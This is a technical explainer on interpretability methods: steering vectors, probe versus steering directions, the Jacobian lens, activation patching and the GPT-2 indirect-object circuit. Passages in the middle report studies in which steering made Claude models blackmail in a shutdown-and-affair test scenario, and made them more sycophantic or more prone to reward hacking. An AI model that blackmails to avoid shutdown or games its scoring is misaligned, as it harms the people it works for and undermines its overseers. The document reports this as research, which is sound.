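The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped 4% of answers in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. The remaining question is how to interpret a direction that has an effect when the block containing it has none as a whole. The block might contain two real signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. Either way, the block's ordinary output on these sentences does not supply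 the signal that the swap seemed to find. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream, which later layers can't bypass, and checking any direction by more than its effect on the final answer.

### How reliably steering works

A steering vector meant to raise a score can do so on average and still lower it on many inputs. If it raises the score by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%, the average change is +1.4.

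Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on individual inputs in 2024. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they varied $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the score of the answer that showed the trait minus the score of the other answer. A negative slope means the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on that question. Every dataset contained some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions had them.

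Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the answer matching the trait was A, and others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the training data by randomising which letter matched the trait. The vectors showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No".

When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt encouraging or discouraging the trait, the vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback for a control method, because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it does not already do.

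Multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how steering affects longer answers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on free text. It had two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, answer ordinary instructions, and applied a method meant to make each answer include one of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

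| Method | Mean score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

The three marks are whole numbers, so an answer's final score is either 0 or at least 1. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76% of the answers steered by difference in means got a zero on at least one mark, even with the best strength the researchers found for each concept. Raising the strength always made the model follow instructions less well. In the earlier of the two layers they tested, raising it past a certain point also made the concept show up less.

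Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because many features had poor labels. They relabelled features in Gemma 2 using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature that was active on posts tagged "baseball" and on few others got the label "baseball". They filtered the features by a measure of their likely effect on output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

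This shows that some features steer much better than the AxBench average suggests, but not that a researcher who needs a particular concept will find a good feature for it. The procedure kept only the concepts that matched well, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance.

Jørgensen and Hansen also think prompting is a slightly unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is the better choice for anyone who just wants the model to mention baseball. But a weak steering effect that beats a random direction still supports an intervention claim about the model's internals, which even a strong effect from a prompt does not.

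### Two features that look like "green"

The concept that a feature seems to represent may not predict what changing the feature will do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, gives an example with two features from a cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but its features help reconstruct the output of MLP blocks in several layers.

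Researchers usually infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it directly promotes. Features A and B were about green by both tests. They came from similar middle layers, and both were active on the same token of a prompt that asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting A had no effect.

Features A and B differed in which later features they affect. The researchers ranked the connections to later features by their strength in the model's weights, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. Feature A mostly led to features for the hexadecimal colour codes used in web pages, such as 00FF00. Feature B led to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model more likely to say "green".

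This suggested a prompt on which A should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited A, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the first null result showed only that A had no visible effect on the answer to the question about grass, not that A was useless.

To see whether this was more than a good anecdote, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting just one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely, varying what it could see about them and the order in which they appeared. The score was

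$$\frac{\text{rank given to the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1},$$

so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it affects | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Opus did little better than chance. The later features helped modestly. In a group of four, going from 0.446 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average rank of about 2.3 to about 2.1. Ten groups is also a small sample. There is stronger evidence that a feature's label gives little idea of whether steering it will affect a particular prompt.

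The same problem came up in a safety test where Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, but only one led to features about acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Adding that feature's direction made the model resort to blackmail, but adding the others did not.

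The connections picked out the right candidate here too, which could save an auditor a lot of time. But this is one scenario, and the result doesn't show how the steering worked. It may have produced something like desperate behaviour or made the model less likely to treat the scenario as a test.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which may be the most detailed steering study of a commercial model so far.

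The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual-stream activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, then averaged across the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions to get a vector for each one. Unrelated properties of the text still affected some of the vectors. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts and removed them from every vector. They say that some confounds probably remain.

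The first step was to check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user reports taking some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, and only the number changes between prompts. As the dose went from safe to dangerous, the activation along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers.

The main steering experiment in the first part of the study concerns the model's preferences. The researchers described 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The more an activity's description activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be ($r = 0.71$). The correlation for the "hostile" vector was −0.74.

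To test whether the vectors could change the ratings, they split the activities into two halves and added a vector only at the tokens describing activities in one half. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard chess scale, a 212-point gain raises a player's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 77%. Across the 35 emotions they tested, a vector's correlation with the original ratings predicted its steering effect well ($r = 0.85$).

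This last result is better evidence than either of the two large effects alone. A generic disturbance would not raise ratings for some emotions and lower them for others, in proportion to correlations measured before any steering. Comparing steered and unsteered activities within the same prompt also strengthens the experiment.

However, the researchers added each vector at half the average norm of the residual stream, across several middle layers. This is a large change, so the effects at ordinary levels of activation could be much smaller. The ratings may also have changed because adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for "format data into tables" changed how the model interpreted the activity, so that it was no longer choosing between the options as written. Finally, the experiment measured a choice between the letters A and B, which may not match what the model would do if given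 the task.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that steering with emotion vectors also changes how often the model engages in blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They call the overall pattern "functional emotions" and stress that it doesn't imply the model feels anything.

The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase, whoever it belongs to, and don't seem to track a lasting mood either. The researchers tried to train a separate probe for a speaker's persistent emotional state. It was right 39% to 83% of the time on held-out dialogues, where chance was about 7%, but on ordinary documents the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. So the evidence supports "adding this vector makes blackmail more likely in this scenario", but not "the model was desperate throughout the conversation".

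### What a steering result licenses

A good steering experiment shows that adding a particular vector, at stated layers, tokens and strengths, changes a stated output on inputs like those tested, and changes it more than a random vector of the same length does. One such claim is that adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity, in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers and at half the typical activation length, makes the model choose that activity more often. This result is useful for controlling the model under the same conditions, for anyone who also knows how often steering has the opposite effect on individual inputs.

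Concluding that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it requires more evidence. The value along the direction should differ between inputs. Swapping in values from real inputs should change the output, and removing the direction should weaken the behaviour. If the vector lies inside one part of the model, swapping all of that part's activations should have a similar effect.

Makelov and colleagues had stronger evidence than steering alone for the residual-stream direction they found in GPT-2. The direction clearly separated sentences with the two name orders. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The researchers could also identify the earlier heads that write to it, so they had begun to identify the parts of the model that produce and use the signal.

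A steering experiment that finds no effect supports weaker conclusions than one that finds an effect. The steering strength may have been too low, another part of the model may have compensated, or the experiment may have used the wrong inputs, as when inhibiting the hex-code feature did not change the model's answer to a question about grass.

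## Why the best direction for reading a concept is not the best for changing it

Linear probes read many concepts well, but their directions often steer badly. In AxBench, they scored less than half as well at steering as the difference in means. A probe can use anything in the activations that helps separate two classes, including correlated noise, and a direction that cancels noise well can be a poor one for steering.

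### An activation with two numbers

Suppose the film-review model's activation had only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Positive reviews average 1 higher than negative ones on $h_1$, and the two classes have the same average on $h_2$. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference in means and the within-class covariance are then

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

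On its own, $h_2$ gives no information about sentiment. But most of the noise in $h_1$ also appears in $h_2$, so subtracting $0.9\,h_2$ removes most of it. If the noise is Gaussian, the best linear probe is

$$w \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu \propto (1,\,-0.9).$$

The gap between the classes is still 1 along this probe, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.19. For Gaussian classes, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $d'$ is the gap divided by the within-class standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. AUROC is therefore about 0.76 along the mean difference, where $d' = 1$, and about 0.95 along the probe, where $d' = 1/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.29$.

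Suppose that later layers read the concept only from $h_1$. A step of length 1 along the mean difference raises $h_1$ by 1. The probe direction, rescaled to length 1, is $(0.74, -0.67)$, so a step of the same length along it raises $h_1$ by only 0.74. It also lowers $h_2$ by 0.67, which could disturb anything else that depends on $h_2$.

Using the probe to check the steering would hide this loss. If we move along the probe direction until the probe's score rises by 1, which is the full gap between the classes, $h_1$ rises by only 0.55. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies robot-control models, uses a stricter test. It shifts the activation until the probe's output equals the value expected for a changed input, then measures how closely the result matches the true counterfactual.

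The result in this example depends on what the later layers compute. If they computed $h_1 - 0.9\,h_2$ themselves, a unit step along the probe would have an effect of 1.35, compared with 1 for a step along the mean difference. Labelled activations can't show which case holds, because they contain no information about how the rest of the model uses them.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how the signal appears in them. In one of their examples, one channel records a brain signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second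 channel from the first to remove the heartbeat, so both channels get weights of equal size. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of the brain would think that both channels contained the signal and might operate in the wrong place.

For a single filter $w$, the corresponding pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h)},$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. In the two-number example with equally common classes, $\Sigma_h w = (0.44, 0)$ and the score's variance is 0.44, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. This is the mean difference. Filter and pattern point the same way if the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues say that real brain data hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

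Many different directions can be used to read a concept almost equally well. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for truth with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the features it relied on changed with the penalty, so they left it out of their main analysis.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that mean-difference probes were about as accurate as logistic regression probes, but their directions had more causal influence on the model's output. The paper compared only these two directions, so it doesn't show how accuracy and causal influence change between them.

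### Between the probe and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

with each direction rescaled to length 1. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for correlated noise, and a very large one gives the mean difference. They state $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry of the activation. In the two-number example $\tau$ is 1, and the trade-off looks like this:

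| $\lambda$ | Direction before rescaling | AUROC | Effect of a unit step if later layers read only $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just below the middle of each model. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much steering raised the log-probability of a question's true answer relative to its most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the log-odds of positive against negative words.

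Steering harder usually has a larger effect, so the researchers compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they set this level to the side effect of the mean-difference direction at one fixed strength. This keeps a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbs the model more, though directions that disturb the model equally on neutral sentences may not do so on the task.

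In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than chance, but steering along it still changed the model's preference between answers.

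A sweep over ten depths covered 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing. The rule for counting these cases allowed some overlap between the two ranges, which occurred in four of the 59. The remaining combination was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model at all.

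The loss in steering effect from using a probe direction is less consistent. In the main runs, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 plus the closing phrase. For truthfulness, the probe and steering prompts also differed by an added instruction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts for probing and steering. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, divided by that of the mean difference.

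| Concept | Model | Main runs | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The 1.30 for Gemma is mostly because the mean difference had less effect without the instruction (0.19, down from 0.56). Even in this case, the best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes did.

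In the main runs, an intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference did. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. So I would not conclude that either the mean difference or a particular intermediate direction is always the best steering vector. But the best probe and the best steering vector still lay in different parts of the family of directions.

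The two-number example seems to capture much of the reason. The 74% in that example is the cosine between the probe and the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering effects by assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference matters. At $\lambda=\tau$ the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which was too little to compensate. The prediction correctly located the best steering directions in all six cases. It underestimated the effects of the intermediate directions for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so other parts of the push must have helped there.

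For a third concept, the difference between the best directions for reading and steering was less marked. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on trivia questions, using a direction that separates questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts from the rest. Steering with the mean difference raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points where they had been wrong and inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had consistently repeated an error. The probe direction worked about as well in Qwen and Gemma, but worse in LLaMA (32 points against 44 on the inconsistent errors). A researcher could reuse a probe direction for steering in such a case, but would have to test it first.

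### Carrying a direction into another model

If probes and steering vectors are different objects, they should need different translations between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. They translated a steering vector $v$ from model A to model B with the forward map, which gives $M_{A\to B}\,v$. To apply A's probe $w$ to B's activations $h_B$, they first mapped those activations back to A. The score is $w^\top M_{B\to A}h_B$, so the translated probe is $M_{B\to A}^\top w$.

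Translating a direction between models with the wrong rule could ruin it. Probes translated into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes in all four cases. With the right rule, probes kept 81% to 91% across all twelve combinations of model pair and concept. Translated mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences. In 11 of the 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

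This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a share of at least 0.8 would count as strong transfer and one below 0.5 as weak. By these rules, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, one showed strong transfer only for the probe, and two showed it for both. AUROC also understates the loss when a good probe's separation shrinks. Measured by $d'$, the probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and the count fell from 11 cases to nine. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering. The twelve cases also come from only three models, so they are not independent.

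### Readable at every layer, steerable at a few

A concept can also be readable at layers where steering along its mean difference has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B that were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers did nothing.

Billa predicts steering success with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to an earlier activation, skipping the layers in between. The measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens's top token is the correct answer. It needs no training and tests whether the activation already lines up with the output, whereas a trained probe can use any direction that separates the classes.

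To compare concepts fairly, Billa built sets of prompts with balanced groups, consistent templates and two possible kinds of answer. Across 24 such sets, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of a target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In a separate demonstration, steering Gemma-2-2B at layer 22 changed its completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

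The explanation is simple. If $C$ stands for the final normalisation and output matrix, and is roughly linear, then

$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d),$$

so adding $d$ raises the target word if $C(d)$ favours that word. The approximation is best in late layers, where little computation remains. But this also makes the result less surprising, since the predictor and the outcome use the same output matrix. Adding a vector that already translates to "Paris" is a good way to make a model say "Paris", and shows little about how the model uses the concept earlier on.

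The correlations are partly due to concepts with almost no logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect. Without these concepts, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in the Pythia and Gemma models but stays at 0.84 or above in the other three. Billa also reports two failures. For odd and even numbers, the accuracy was 0.27, but the steering direction did not favour the word "odd". For gender, the direction favoured "she", but the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4, and steering barely raised it.

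The rule probably applies best to concepts that a single next word expresses. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, steering for truthfulness was strongest at middle depths and fell towards zero in the upper layers of LLaMA and Gemma. Sentiment, which unlike truthfulness they measured by the next word, stayed steerable in those layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes vectors that steer the model even though the logit lens does not reveal the answer. Adding a learned correction to the lens at each layer still failed to reveal it in 93% of those cases. These vectors seem to carry an abstract instruction rather than a particular answer. Low alignment with the output therefore suggests that steering towards a particular word will be weak, but other methods of steering may still work.

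### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it ignores what the remaining layers do. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates their average effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here describing how a small change to one activation would change another. For layer $\ell$, the lens computes

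$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

averaging over positions $t$, the same or later positions $t'$, and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, it multiplies the activation by $J_\ell$ and applies the usual normalisation and output matrix. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

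The lens gives each word a direction at each layer, which researchers can use for reading or steering. In the two-number example, if later layers read only $h_1$ to produce the word "great", the lens direction for "great" would be $(1, 0)$ however strongly the noise was correlated. Used as a probe, this direction would get an AUROC of only 0.76, because it is based on what the model responds to rather than on what best separates the labels.

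The readout matrix is built from the effects of small changes, so it supports an intervention claim about their average effect over the prompts used to build it. Applying the matrix to a new activation is only a measurement. If the top word is "Spanish", the activation lies in a direction that made "Spanish" more likely on average over those earlier prompts. Predicting a property such as the passage's language from these readouts is a decoding claim, which needs checking against labels. To show that the model is using the word on this prompt, we have to intervene on this prompt.

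Averaging causes some of the uncertainty. If an activation promotes a word in half of contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a local linear approximation with a bias, and finds that its readouts mostly concern the near future and a small number of concepts. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, which corrupt an average that weights every position equally. Its revised lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readouts.

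Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a concept's presence in a readout shows that the model is using it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages and four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the text, and detecting a switch to another language. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout in all four. The researchers then swapped the activation's values along the "Spanish" and "French" directions. Sonnet now named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the first two kinds of answer on almost every trial but hardly changed the other two, so the readout was causally relevant to only some of the tasks.

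In another experiment, they asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They also built mean-difference vectors for such intermediate concepts and split each vector into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the concept there. The largest part of a mean-difference vector therefore need not be the part that most affects the answer.

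## How a circuit is found and tested

Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model can change its answer from 8 to 6, but the swap doesn't show which parts of the model turn an animal into a number of legs. Circuit analysis looks for those parts. The usual procedure is:

1. Choose a behaviour and a metric for it, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.
2. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are parts such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the routes by which one part's output reaches another.
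3. Write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect that matters to the behaviour.
4. Copy activations between the two runs of each pair to find the parts that affect the metric.
5. Work out what each of these parts does, and test that as well.

Step 4 is activation patching. Call the input that produces the behaviour "clean" and its partner "corrupted". The researcher copies one part's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and checks how much of the behaviour comes back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, scores this as

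$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $g$ is the metric, and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. If the logit difference is 4 on the clean input, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after the patch, recovery is 0.75.

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results can differ. Suppose either of two heads can supply the right answer. Restoring one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting one in the clean run doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. A researcher who only corrupted heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that interpretability experiments systematically miss such causes.

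Researchers average these scores over many pairs and usually report only the average. Under a standard bound that Asiaee uses, 738 runs are enough to estimate average recovery to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. A researcher who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good needs wider intervals.

### The indirect-object circuit

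In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Makelov and colleagues later used the same task to search for misleading directions.

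Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. They paired each sentence with another from the same template that used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and there was no single right answer.

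Ordinary patching mixes a head's direct effect with its effects through later heads. The researchers separated these effects with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along routes to a chosen receiver that don't pass through other heads. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the right name's logit. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to that name. To test whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers took the activation at each name token and computed what each head would output if it attended only to that token. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

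The next step was to find what makes these "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". This search found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. A further search found the heads that supply these four with information about the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do |
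|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
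| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Together, the groups carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

The researchers also tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or only its position. They replaced the heads' output with output from sentences where the position signal was different. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the replacement output came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position, which is a much more specific finding than showing that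 they matter to the task.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, called backup heads, had taken over their function. The researchers suspect that the backup heads arose because the model was trained with dropout, which rewards redundancy, but they did not test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

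To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the model and check whether the behaviour remains. The result depends on how they switch it off. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, probably because later parts of the model rely on its average output. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences from the same template. This keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

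Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when only the heads in $X$ work normally. The researchers used three criteria.

*Faithfulness* means that the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit had a gap of only about 0.1, even though it left out the backup and negative heads, which the model uses.

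*Completeness* means that the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small. If a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either one is faithful by itself but incomplete, because removing all its heads leaves the circuit empty while the model still works. With 26 heads there are too many subsets to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets chosen step by step to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and whole groups gave small gaps, but the subsets chosen step by step gave gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

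*Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ changes the result. Every head passed this test, though removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

The circuit passes the tests for faithfulness and minimality but fails the hardest test of completeness. The 87% faithfulness score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the MLP blocks were still running. Removing any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit explains how information about names moves between tokens, but not what the MLP blocks contribute.

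A test on new kinds of sentences is in some ways more convincing. If the model works by rejecting repeated names, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues repeated the right name by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

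### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues define two scores that apply to any circuit and any metric:

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{\text{score with the circuit ablated}}{\text{score of the intact model}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{score with only the circuit working}}{\text{score of the intact model}}.$$

Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.90 on some task. With the circuit ablated, its accuracy is 0.30, and with everything except the circuit ablated, it is 0.72. Then

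$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{0.30}{0.90}\approx 0.67, \qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{0.72}{0.90}=0.80.$$

Removing the circuit eliminates two thirds of the performance (its necessity), and the circuit alone preserves four fifths (its sufficiency). These need not add up to 1, because parts can be redundant or depend on each other. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87 on the logit difference when the MLP blocks are left running. The three name mover heads have a necessity of only 0.05, although they do most of the copying in the intact model.

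Neither formula corrects for guessing. On a task with two possible answers, a model would still be right half the time after an ablation removed all the relevant information. Its necessity score would be only $1-0.50/0.90\approx0.44$, and an empty circuit would get a sufficiency score of 0.56. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets containing the same number of parts, which would reveal the problem.

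### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues searched by hand. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) automates the search. It starts at the output and patches each edge in turn, deleting the edge if the metric changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, and the result depends on the threshold and the order of testing.

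Edge attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. If an edge carries the activation $h_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean input and $h_{\text{corrupted}}$ on the corrupted one, its score is

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}\cdot\left(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}}\right),$$

where $M$ is now the metric. The derivative measures how fast the metric changes with the activation, and the bracket is the size of the change. One run on each input and one backward pass, the computation that training uses to get gradients, are enough to score every edge in the model.

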